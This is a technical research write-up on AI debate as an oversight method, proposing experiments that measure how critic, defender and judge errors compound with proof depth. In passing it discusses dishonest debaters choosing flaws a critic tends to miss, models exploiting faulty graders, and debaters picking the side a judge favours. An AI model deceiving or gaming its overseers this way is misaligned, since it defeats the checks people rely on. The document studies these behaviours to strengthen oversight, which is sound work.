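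Differences in ability could produce this rise. If one agent in three solved every puzzle and the other two solved none, the average agent would solve 33% of puzzles at every size, and the implied rate per player would climb from 0.76 at four players to 0.87 at eight without any agent improving. The two weak agents could also outvote the strong one, which might be why the vote did worse than the average agent. If so, much of the improvement during discussion may have come from weaker agents adopting a stronger agent's answers.

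The rates would be only descriptive even if all the agents were equally able, because the roles constrain each other. An agent that names Uma as the only spy must also get Xavier's role wrong, so a single misunderstanding causes two errors. The roles also don't correspond to steps in a proof. A team that goes through the example in order discusses Uma before Xavier, although Uma's role can't be deduced until Xavier's is known. The prompt for this stage even told the agents to disregard the other players' roles. Larger puzzles have more text and more roles to get right as well as longer chains of inference, so the decline with size doesn't measure the effect of depth alone.

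The correction rates are the most useful results for studying compounding. Agents that began the discussion of a player in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the teams, only 3.6%. The correction rate varies greatly between models and may also depend on which other agents made the same mistake. In a judged debate, the opponent has a reason to look for errors, but if both debaters are copies of one model, they may share the weakness that caused the error.

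Wu and colleagues use "debate depth" to mean the number of times the team goes through all the players, which is the number of rounds in this report's terms. A second round did not significantly change the share of roles correct. Their regression estimates a gain of 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of about 5.

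### Discussion compared with revising alone

Comparing accuracy before and after a discussion can't show that the discussion was responsible for a change, since the agents also had more chances to think. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking. They gave teams of ten copies of a small model three rounds. In the discussion condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' reasoning and answers before revising its own. In one control, each copy revised its answer alone, and in the other, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The ten copies then voted.

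The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, formal logic and accounting.

| Questions | Model | One model, one attempt | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
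| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Discussion never beat revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the four comparisons with Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the better control. In the first row, discussion more than doubled Qwen's accuracy, but so did revising alone, which shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Without a revising-alone control, nobody can tell how much of the improvement on the knight-and-knave puzzles came from exchanging arguments. However, the teams in that experiment mixed strong and weak models, so exchanging arguments could help them much more than it could help copies of one small model.

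Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often an agent in a discussion abandoned a correct answer from one round to the next, and how often it corrected a wrong one. On MMLU-Hard, Llama abandoned 21.4% of its correct answers and corrected 15.8% of its wrong ones. These rates correspond to *e* and *r* in the model of a reasoner that can recover, but apply to rounds instead of steps in an argument. If they stayed constant, accuracy would settle at 15.8/(15.8 + 21.4), or about 42%. The individual agents' accuracy after three rounds was 43.8%. For Qwen on the same questions, the calculation gives 59%, and the actual accuracy was 59.9%.

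Both models had therefore reached the level at which losses and corrections balance, so further rounds would probably not have raised their accuracy. Qwen was still improving on GSM-Hard, where its agents had reached 56.1% accuracy by the third round. Its loss and correction rates there, 6.9% and 18.8%, imply an eventual accuracy of about 73%.

Ministral's agents lost 70% of their correct answers on GSM-Hard, but some of those losses may be unfinished responses, because agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, Ministral wrote so much after reading other agents' reasoning that most of its answers were cut off. The researchers then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU-Hard but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard.

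Restricting what the agents discuss may work better. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), the agents find where their reasoning diverges and discuss only that part. With Qwen2.5-7B, this beat the best conventional method by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. This resembles a debate that descends to one disputed subclaim. But the questions are natural ones without a known proof, and the point where two agents diverge may not be where either went wrong, since both may have started from the same false belief.

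### How depth might change the value of a critic

None of these experiments varied only the number of steps between the answer and the point in dispute while keeping the models and the type of problem fixed. None planted an error at a known depth or recorded which available challenges would have led to the error. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did not compare PrOntoQA's shorter proofs with its longer ones.

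Still, if the critic must be better than the judge, the benefit of criticism may depend on depth. Suppose GPT-5.5 criticizes an answer to a ProLong problem, and the judge is one of the models that approached chance soon after depth 10. At depth 2 the judge can solve the problem alone, so the critic has nothing to add. The critic's advantage over the judge should be largest somewhere between depths 10 and 16, then shrink once GPT-5.5 begins to fail too. An experiment that tested this pair at a single depth could therefore show a large benefit or none.

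Even when the critic correctly names a missing fact, the judge has two things to check. It can confirm that the fact is missing by searching the list, which takes longer in a longer problem but not in a deeper one. It must also confirm that the answer depends on the fact, by following the rules from the fact up to the answer. When the critic makes its whole case in one speech, this second check grows with every level. A debate that moves down one level at a time could spare the judge the second check, because the debaters would settle how each claim depends on the next before the judge checks anything.

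## Turning a generated proof into a debate

The debate proposed here moves down a proof one level at a time, and most parts of its design have precedents.

### The rules

*First-Order Provenance Games* (Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn, 2013) turns rule-based proofs into a two-player game to explain database query results. The first player claims that a fact follows from the database and names a rule that yields it. The second player picks a condition of that rule and claims that it fails. The first player then has to support that condition, and play continues until one player has no move left and loses. If the condition is negative, the players swap roles.

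In an AI debate, the first player becomes the defender, the second becomes the critic, and a judge settles the last point. Each level works as follows:

1. The defender cites one rule and states its conditions.
2. The critic disputes either one condition or the use of the rule.
3. If the critic disputes a condition, the defender either supports it with another rule, which takes the debate down a level, or says that it is a listed fact.
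4. The debate ends when the critic disputes the use of a rule or the defender appeals to the list. The judge checks that one rule application or that one fact.

Li and colleagues use the same basic moves, but in their framework the subclaims determine whether the claim is true or false. With logical rules, a false condition shows only that the cited rule doesn't prove the claim, and another rule may still prove it. The defender of a true claim can therefore lose by citing the wrong rule. Restricting the defender to listed rules limits a tactic that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns about, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy problem into needlessly hard ones.

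In the human debates run by Barnes and colleagues, a debater could raise several objections at once, the dishonest debater chose which contested objection to pursue, and the judge could read earlier rounds for context. Those rules were meant to make the test hard, but they would make errors harder to count. Here the critic makes one choice per level and the judge sees only the final point, so each mistake can be traced to one participant.

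A program can work out in advance which choices are mistakes. It starts from the positions where a player has no moves and works backward, labeling every position as won or lost. Köhler and colleagues call a move bad if it gives the opponent a better outcome than necessary, and the same definition applies here. A critic facing a false claim is in a winning position and makes a mistake if it disputes something true. A critic facing a well-supported true claim loses whatever it does, so none of its choices counts as a mistake.

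The program also has to parse the moves, so debaters could fill in sentence templates like those of Saparov and He. Fixed wording also prevents a problem that Barnes and colleagues found, where a dishonest debater claimed to have meant something else when challenged.

### Bo's debate

Here is a debate over "Bo is green" under these rules.

| Level | Claim | Defender's support | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
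| 1 | Bo is green | Kind things are green. Bo is kind. | Bo is kind |
| 2 | Bo is kind | Rough and quiet things are kind. Bo is rough. Bo is quiet. | Bo is rough |
| 3 | Bo is rough | Round and cold things are rough. Bo is round. Bo is cold. | Bo is cold |

The defender replies that "Bo is cold" is a listed fact, and the judge looks it up. In the original problem the fact is there, so the defender wins. In the unprovable version, which lacks that fact, the debate can be word for word the same, but the judge doesn't find the fact and the critic wins.

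If the critic in the unprovable version disputes "Bo is quiet" at level 2 instead, the false claim wins and the program records a critic error at that level. The same choice would not be an error in the original problem, because the critic had already lost.

Bo's problem is too easy for a real experiment. The critic can find "Bo is quiet" on the list and dispute "Bo is rough" by elimination. The defender has only one rule for each conclusion, so it has little chance of making a mistake.

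Every claim above the bottom level should rest on two conditions that need proofs of the same depth, so that the critic has a real choice. Such a tree with eight levels has 256 facts and 255 rule applications. If one fact is missing, a critic that picks conditions at random finds the gap in one of every 256 debates on average. Debates can also start from claims lower in the tree, which reduces their depth while keeping the text the same length.

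The defender needs decoys, which are extra rules with a true conclusion but a condition that fails. For "Bo is kind", the list might also contain "quiet and small things are kind", along with rules that form a plausible but incomplete proof of "Bo is small". A defender that cites this decoy puts a true claim at risk. Without decoys, an experiment would mostly measure whether the defender can copy rules correctly.

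A useful control replaces the descent with a single choice. The defender writes out the whole proof and the critic points to one step, as in the two-speech circuit debate and an earlier protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The critic then chooses once among many steps instead of repeatedly choosing between two conditions. If critics do much better in this control than in the descent, the repeated choices are probably part of the problem.

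### A false side worth arguing

The best false claims are near misses, which would follow if the list contained one more fact. Juran and colleagues' generator adds near misses as distractors. *PUG* (2018) describes a database tool that records failed rule derivations as well as successful ones, so an experimenter could also find near misses by searching its output for rules with a single failed condition.

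Missing premises are hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six models on reasoning about images, and both groups had more trouble spotting an omitted premise than a contradiction or an invented detail. Juran and colleagues found a similar weakness in small models they had trained on logic problems. The models kept answering that the conclusion followed after a required premise was removed.

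The defender of a near miss can assert the missing fact or misapply a rule, for example by dropping a condition and arguing that Bo is kind because rough things are kind. The critic can dispute the rule immediately, so misapplying one can end the debate several levels early. The experimenter should record both the depth of the problem and the level where the debate ended.

Kinship problems allow an argument in which every listed fact is true and only a combination is wrong. Take the family in which Kate is Brett's granddaughter, and let the defender claim that she is his niece:

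```
Kate is Brett's niece
├── Boyd is Brett's brother                (false)
│   ├── Frank is Brett's son               stated
│   └── Boyd is Frank's brother            stated
└── Kate is Boyd's daughter
    ├── Jim is Boyd's son                  stated
    └── Kate is Jim's sister               stated
```

A brother's daughter is a niece, so the top step is valid. The error is in the step to "Boyd is Brett's brother", because a son's brother is a son. Each subclaim rests on two stated facts, so the critic can't find the false one by elimination. The judge needs the composition table and has to check one entry in it.

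After each edit, a solver should confirm that the false claim has no proof. Juran and colleagues also attach a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which everything on the list holds but the conclusion doesn't. A world in which Bo is round and quiet and has no other properties is a sufficient countermodel for the unprovable version of Bo's problem.

The experimenter also has to check each depth separately for clues in the wording. In one of Juran and colleagues' training sets, deep proofs of contradictions more often involved a negated hypothesis. The share of negated hypotheses differed between the two labels by 0.34 in the deep set and by only 0.13 in the shallow one. A judge that relied on this clue would seem to get better as arguments got deeper.

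### Planted errors and real ones

The experimenter can control where the support for a false claim fails by choosing which fact to delete, and can also plant an error in the defence of a true claim. To plant an error, a program plays the defender and supports the claim correctly down to a chosen level, then cites a decoy. The debate follows only one path, so the program must place the error on whichever branch the critic has taken. In an eight-level debate, an error planted at level 2 leaves the critic seven choices to get right, and one planted at level 6 leaves three. The experimenter can therefore vary the number of choices without changing the length of the debate.

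*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) is a close precedent from research on how people check a model's reasoning. It describes 42 reasoning traces, each with one planted error that participants had to locate and classify. The researchers checked by hand that each trace contained only the intended error, but a program can do this for generated logic problems.

Planted errors can make a critic look better than it is. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to recognize planted errors in their reasoning. For multiplication, their error generator could reproduce at least 95% of each model's real mistakes exactly. Yet Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of the errors made by a version of the model trained without them. On small sudoku puzzles,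 Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8%. The researchers conclude that a model's real mistakes depend on the context in ways that randomly placed ones don't, so making planted errors look realistic isn't enough.

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, correct final answers were on average 64.5% less frequent when the error was in the model's own answer. This is encouraging for debate, where the critic reads someone else's argument. But when Tsui presented errors that models had really made as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

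That is far from Arkoudas and Batzoglou's result, in which strong models rejected all 928 of their own faulty proof steps. Those models were more capable and were given each step by itself, and either difference could explain the gap. A critic that is a copy of the defender may therefore detect planted errors well and the defender's own errors poorly. The experiment should estimate the critic's error rate on each kind separately.

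A dishonest defender can also choose its errors. Suppose the critic misses 2% of most kinds of flaw but 40% of one rare kind, which makes up a tenth of the planted errors. The critic's average miss rate is 5.8%, yet a defender that always uses the rare kind succeeds 40% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning and found that random grading errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the model could find and exploit led to plateaus or collapse. Miss rates on planted errors are weak evidence of how often a defender will succeed after training against the same critic for a long time.

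### Keeping the judge weaker

One way to weaken the judge is to hide the facts and rules from it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did this in three reading tasks, where only the debaters saw the article and a program marked exact quotations as verified. Every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. Debate may therefore help more by passing on information than by exposing bad reasoning. Hiding the premises also creates a problem for near misses, because a critic can't quote a fact that isn't there. A program would have to tell the judge whether a disputed sentence is among the premises.

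Another option is to use a smaller model as the judge and show it everything, as Elasky and colleagues did. This is closer to the intended use of debate, in which the supervisor is less capable than the debaters. But a smaller model may also be worse at reading long lists, following the rules of the debate or resisting a confident tone, and researchers can't tell from a mistaken verdict which of these went wrong.

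The third option is to limit what the judge may read. The judge could be as capable as the debaters but see only the last claim and the relevant rule or part of the list, much like the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' (2023) protocols. This is the best way to study compounding, because the judge can't correct a mistake made earlier in the debate. But the experiment no longer tests whether a judge can follow an argument, and the judge's error rate may be close to zero. That rate shouldn't be assumed to hold for a judge who reads a whole debate.

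A sensible order is to run the debates with the reading limit first, then repeat them with a smaller model that sees the full transcript. Any drop in accuracy then measures the effect of the harder judging task.

A judge that can see the full text might ignore the debate and solve the problem itself. The simplest safeguard is to test the judge alone at every depth and use only depths where it performs close to chance. Making problems deeper is easy. The original PrOntoQA generator has only 17 category names, which limits the length of its chains, but *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses new problems with up to 64 steps. Experimenters could also make the judge answer without writing out its reasoning. This probably wouldn't make it a much worse judge, since Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that written reasoning made their judges no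 better and often worse.

A current model debating with access to a code interpreter could translate the list into Prolog and run it, and its error rate would then reflect Prolog's reasoning instead of its own. Debaters should therefore have no code execution during the main experiment, and the experimenter should log every tool call. Debates in which a model used a solver are still informative, but they should be grouped with those in which a solver is the debater.

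### Replacing each role with a solver

The verdict in a one-path debate depends on the defender's error rate *a*, the critic's chance *s* of picking a false subclaim and the judge's error rate *j*. A solver makes no errors, so replacing one or more participants with it separates the effects of these rates.

The table lists the eight combinations. The values in its last two columns follow from the rates in the earlier eight-level example (*a* = 0.01, *s* = 0.95, *j* = 0.02) if errors are independent.

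| Defender | Critic | Judge | What it measures | True claims upheld | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Solver | Solver | Bugs in the experiment | 100% | 100% |
| Model | Solver | Solver | *a*, from true claims | 92% | 100% |
| Solver | Model | Solver | *s*, from false claims | 100% | 66% |
| Solver | Solver | Model | *j*, from both | 98% | 98% |
| Model | Model | Solver | *a* and *s* together | 92% | 66% |
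| Model | Solver | Model | *a* and *j* together | 90% | 98% |
| Solver | Model | Model | *s* and *j* together | 98% | 65% |
| Model | Model | Model | The full debate | 90% | 65% |

Each row with one model isolates one rate, while the rows with two models show whether the participants affect one another. If debates between a model defender and a model critic catch only 50% of false claims instead of 66%, the defender is probably finding flaws that this critic tends to miss. If these debates uphold more than 92% of true claims, the critic is overlooking some of the defender's mistakes. Comparing these results across model families would show whether copies of one model miss the same errors.

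Interactions with the judge should be small if the judge sees only one fact or rule in fixed wording, but they may not disappear, because a model critic could lead the debate to facts that are harder to look up. If the judge reads the whole transcript, persuasion can also matter. In that case, solvers and models should use the same templates, or the judge might recognize the solver by its style.

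A solver defending a false claim is the one role with no perfect player, because every move loses to a perfect critic. It needs a policy instead, such as choosing at random among the available near misses or delaying exposure as long as possible. Köhler and colleagues' method can calculate the delaying policy. The measured value of *s* applies only to the policy used. Running both policies would show how much a defender can gain without knowing anything about its critic.

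### Assigned and chosen sides

In most debate experiments, the researchers assign the sides. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, tells debaters that winning is the main objective and forbids them to concede. Assigning sides gives researchers as many true and false claims as they need at each depth. But debaters assigned a false claim can argue for it half-heartedly, because commercial models are trained to be honest. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suggest that this training may handicap the dishonest side.

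Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions before having them debate. The models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. These questions had no correct answers, so the result may not carry over to logic problems. If it does, assigned debates may make false claims look easier to catch than they would be if the defender believed them.

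Letting debaters choose their side can leave too few debates in which the chosen side is wrong. On tasks without a hidden article, the model in Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiments chose the correct answer 84% of the time. At that rate, 128 questions give only about 20 debates with a wrong choice. The researchers point out that those questions are also likely to be harder than average. In a study of depth, the share of wrong choices would rise with depth, so an apparent change in the critic's error rate might only reflect a different selection of problems. Debaters also do not always choose sincerely. Carro and colleagues found that models tended to choose the position they expected the judge to favour.

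Critics can also choose which condition to dispute, as they did in the debates run by Elasky and colleagues. A critic fails to *detect* an error when it accepts a false claim, and fails to *locate* the error when it disputes the wrong condition. Only the second failure compounds with depth, so the two should be counted separately, as GPT-5.5's results on ProLong suggest.

One set of debates can serve both purposes. Before assigning sides, the experimenter should ask each model privately whether the claim follows from the list, then have it argue both sides of every problem in separate debates. The assigned debates provide the error rates. To see what would happen if models chose their sides, the experimenter can select the debates in which the assigned side matches the private answer, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) did. The remaining debates cover the same problems with the sides reversed,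 so they show how much of any difference comes from the problems themselves.

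## Estimating the error rate per step

A solver can label every statement in a debate about a generated problem as true or false. To calculate error rates from these labels, the experimenter also has to count the chances to err, which differ between participants.

The critic can make a mistake only while the claim under dispute is false. Its error rate at level *k* is the number of debates in which it disputes something true for the first time at that level, divided by the number that reached the level with the claim still false. For a defender of true claims, the rate is the number of debates in which it states a false condition for the first time at level *k*, divided by the number that reached the level without a false condition.

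The numbers in the table are invented. A model criticized 400 false claims that a solver defended, and defended 400 true claims that a solver criticized. Every debate had six levels, with two conditions per rule.

| Level | False claims: debates left | Critic's first errors | Critic's error rate | True claims: debates left | Defender's first errors | Defender's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
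| 1 | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 368 | 22 | 6.0% | 396 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 346 | 17 | 4.9% | 392 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 329 | 10 | 3.0% | 389 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 319 | 6 | 1.9% | 384 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 313 | 3 | 1.0% | 380 | 4 | 1.1% |
| After 6 | 310 | | | 376 | | |

The critic reached the gap in 310 of 400 debates (77.5%), and the defender made no errors in 376 of 400 (94%). If a model judge misreads the last claim 2% of the time, debates with models in all three roles should catch 76% of false claims and uphold 92% of true ones. The experimenter has to check this prediction on new debates, because multiplying the success rates in the table will always give 310 out of 400 for the debates they were calculated from.

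### Reading the curve

The defender's error rate is flat, so the simple formula with a constant rate of about 1% fits it well. The critic's rate falls from 8% to 1%, which might suggest the critic improves as the debate goes on. If so, two more levels would barely reduce the share of false claims caught, which would be 74% in an eight-level debate.

That forecast is probably far too optimistic, because the choices are not equally hard. Each of the two conditions rests on 32 facts at level 1, but by level 6 each is a single fact that the critic can look up. An eight-level problem adds two choices at the top, where each condition rests on 128 and 64 facts respectively. If the critic errs 12% and 10% of the time at those two levels, the debate catches only 60% of false claims. Experimenters should therefore tabulate errors by the number of levels remaining as well as the number already argued.

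The error rate per step can also seem to rise because later steps are harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, numbering each one, adding two integers and flagging any code that had appeared before. The error rate for flagging codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But for codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The rise came from repeats after much longer gaps, which by design occurred only late in the ledger, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones.

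Final accuracy can still be a clue when it falls faster than a constant error rate per step allows. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles about rearranging a list. GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 0.78<sup>3</sup>, or 47%, of the thirty-move puzzles. A fixed mixture of easy and hard puzzles can't explain the difference, because mixing makes accuracy fall more slowly than it would at a constant rate. Either the model errs more as it goes along or the longer puzzles have harder steps.

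Averages over several models can hide such a decline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33.0% that a constant error rate predicts. But the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives. Fitting a single slope can also hide changes in the failure rate over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task in which models had to keep waiting instead of eating. Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate peaked at the start and rose again in minutes 14 to 19.

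### Do errors cause more errors?

Guo and colleagues also measured how often a model errs right after a correct step (3.1%) and right after a mistake (8.9%). The second rate is nearly three times the first, but differences in puzzle difficulty could produce this gap even if no mistake caused another. For example, suppose that all solutions were equally long, and that 78% had a constant error rate of 1% while the other 22%, on harder puzzles, had a constant rate of 11.4%. The pooled data would show the same 3.1% and 8.9%.

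Most evidence on whether one error makes the next more likely doesn't separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The paper notes that errors aren't spread randomly across tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Showing that the earlier error causes the later one requires changing the history while keeping the next step the same.

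A prefix test does this. The experimenter gives a debater an argument that already runs down to level *k* and measures its next move. The argument comes in three versions:

- a correct one, written by the solver
- one that the debater itself wrote in an earlier debate
- a flawed one, which matches the correct version except for a planted error

All three have to lead to the same next choice. For example, to test a critic at level 5, a program can defend a true claim and cite a decoy at that level. In the flawed version, the program has also cited a decoy at level 2, and the critic has disputed that decoy's true condition instead of its false one. Both versions then reach the same decoy at level 5.

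| Result | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The error rate is the same after every history and at every level | Constant error rate |
| The rate rises with *k* even after correct histories | Longer histories make the next step harder |
| The rate is higher after flawed histories than after correct ones | Earlier errors cause later ones |
| The debater withdraws the planted error | Correction |

Histories the debater wrote itself show how much harm its errors do at their natural rate. The error-free ones are a useful control, because a model may continue its own wording more easily than the solver's.

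Correct histories also prevent debates from dropping out. In the invented table, only 319 of the 400 false claims reached level 5 with the critic still on track, and these were probably the easier ones. With a correct history written by the solver, the critic can face the level-5 choice in all 400. If it errs on 4% of them instead of 1.9%, the loss of hard problems explains part of the falling curve.

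The prefixes can come from real failures too. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cuts wrong solutions to mathematics problems at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of their length, then has the model continue each prefix 32 times. These repeated continuations give a recovery rate for each cut.

### What prefix tests have found

Sinha and colleagues effectively ran a prefix test when they planted wrong running totals among a model's earlier answers. Their results for the largest models separate two effects that usually occur together, that of a long history and that of errors in it. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so scale had largely removed the effect of length. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals increased.

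The models that reasoned before answering may have avoided harm from earlier errors because their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. For models that didn't reason first, showing only the most recent turns helped, while asking the model to recheck its earlier totals gave mixed results. A debate that follows one path can also show only the most recent turns, because the next move depends only on the current claim and the list of facts and rules.

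In a follow-up, Serval raised the record number in one of the model's past answers by ten in each of 20 runs. The model kept counting from the wrong number every time and never returned to the right one. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, every later step would be correct, since the model added one each time. Experimenters should therefore score errors that persist separately from errors that cause new ones. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, do this for a calculation of 196 dependent steps. They insert the model's first error into an exact program and compute what the final answer would be if nothing else had gone wrong.

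When Serval stated the correct number before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A program that restates the disputed claim at each level of a debate could have a similar effect. Restating the claim may be a good feature for a protocol, but experimenters have to do it the same way in every condition.

How much this matters depends on the rules of the debate. If the first error decides the verdict, the later errors it causes can't change the result. Later errors do matter if debaters can reopen an earlier level, or if minor slips that don't decide the verdict, such as a misquoted rule, stay in the transcript and make a decisive error more likely.

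Errors can compound even when the failure rate stays flat across steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each earlier error adds to the chance of failure at later steps. If the steps are equally hard, the failure rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)<sup>*t* − 1</sup>, where *q* is the rate without earlier errors and *c* is the strength of the effect. If the steps get easier, as a critic's choices do at greater depth, the drop in difficulty can cancel out the effect of earlier errors.

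A debate that never returns to an earlier level has a correction rate of zero by design, so the experimenter must change the rules to measure correction, for example by adding a move that withdraws an earlier statement. Not every right answer should count as a correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts models' responses to a planted false step into three types: ignoring the step, explicitly correcting it, and building on it. A model that ignores the step may reach the right answer while leaving the false statement in place for the judge to read. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite an error injected into their written reasoning.

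Debaters may not use a withdrawal move even when they have reason to. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures understate how often agents correct errors, because a run saved by a correction would probably not have failed and so would not be in the sample.

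### Separating depth from what grows with it

Deeper problems usually have more text and longer debates, and sometimes more conditions per rule. A crossed design varies these features independently and tests every combination.

| Feature | Low | High | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 levels | 6 levels | Start from a lower or higher claim in the same tree |
| Branching | 2 conditions per rule | 4 conditions per rule | Generate two sets of trees |
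| Text | 6,000 sentences | 12,000 sentences | Add unrelated facts and rules |
| Exchanges per level | 1 | 2 | Let the critic ask a question before it chooses |

This gives 16 combinations, or 32 when true and false claims are scored separately. Even the shorter text has to be fairly long, because it must fit the largest tree, which needs 4,096 facts and 1,365 rules. The small trees need enough padding to match that length. ProLong used the same approach in its shared programs to separate depth from length.

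Padding can itself cause errors. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but it lost count in none of the runs without that text. Its errors in adding the two integers changed little. Padding therefore belongs in the list of facts and rules rather than between the debaters' moves, though even there it may impair one skill more than another.

Guesses are wrong more often when there is more branching. Suppose a critic recognizes the false condition 90% of the time and otherwise guesses. It errs at 5% of levels with two conditions and at 7.5% with four. Over six levels, it would reach the gap in 74% of debates with two conditions and 63% with four, although its reasoning is equally good in both. The experimenter can correct for this by dividing the error rate by the chance that a guess is wrong (1/2 or 3/4), which gives 10% in both cases.

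A critic may also have a habit, such as disputing whichever condition comes first. Shuffling the conditions keeps this habit from being mistaken for skill. Models tended to answer "unprovable" on ProLong, which is another reason to score true and false claims separately.

### How many debates

The number of debates needed depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Over ten levels, success rates of 95% and 97% per level lead to 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 59.9% and 0.97<sup>10</sup> = 73.7% of debates without an error. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of debates in each condition is about

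*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two shares. This comes to 177, and a slightly more exact formula gives 180.

Counting first errors at each level hardly reduces the number of debates needed to estimate a constant error rate, since the final outcome already contains nearly all the information about it. Counting by level does show whether the rate is constant. Detecting a rise from 3% in the first five levels to 5% in the last five takes about 360 debates.

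The crossed design has 32 cells. Running 180 debates in each, or 5,760 in total, is enough to compare any two cells. If only the overall effect of each feature matters, about 23 debates per cell would be enough, because each comparison combines eight cells with the feature set low and eight with it set high.

All these numbers hold only if the debates are independent. If 20 debates share one set of facts and rules, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of debates grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 180 to about 520. It is better to generate a new set for each debate, or to compute uncertainty by resampling whole sets, much as Serval resampled whole runs. Repeated debates on one problem are still useful for measuring how much problems differ in difficulty, as Zhao proposes for agents.

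Errors can also cluster by type. According to *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), one or two types of error account for most failures on each task. In one task with 50 steps, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. An average error rate then depends heavily on how often the generator produces the situation that triggers the common error.

The count should also include unfinished debates. Pai and Xian report that gpt-oss-120b got the right answer in 21 of 34 completed runs with one provider, or 62%. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Some of these were development runs the researchers had aborted, but if all of them counted as failures, the success rate would be 20%. Debates probably loop or run out of tokens more often at greater depth, so leaving out unfinished debates would make deep debates look better than they are.

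### Whether honesty pays

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether a debater does better by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge that believes whatever it hears. If the debater chooses its own answer and is usually right, the judge will be highly accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. But the judge would have believed a lie too, so the debater has no reason to be honest.

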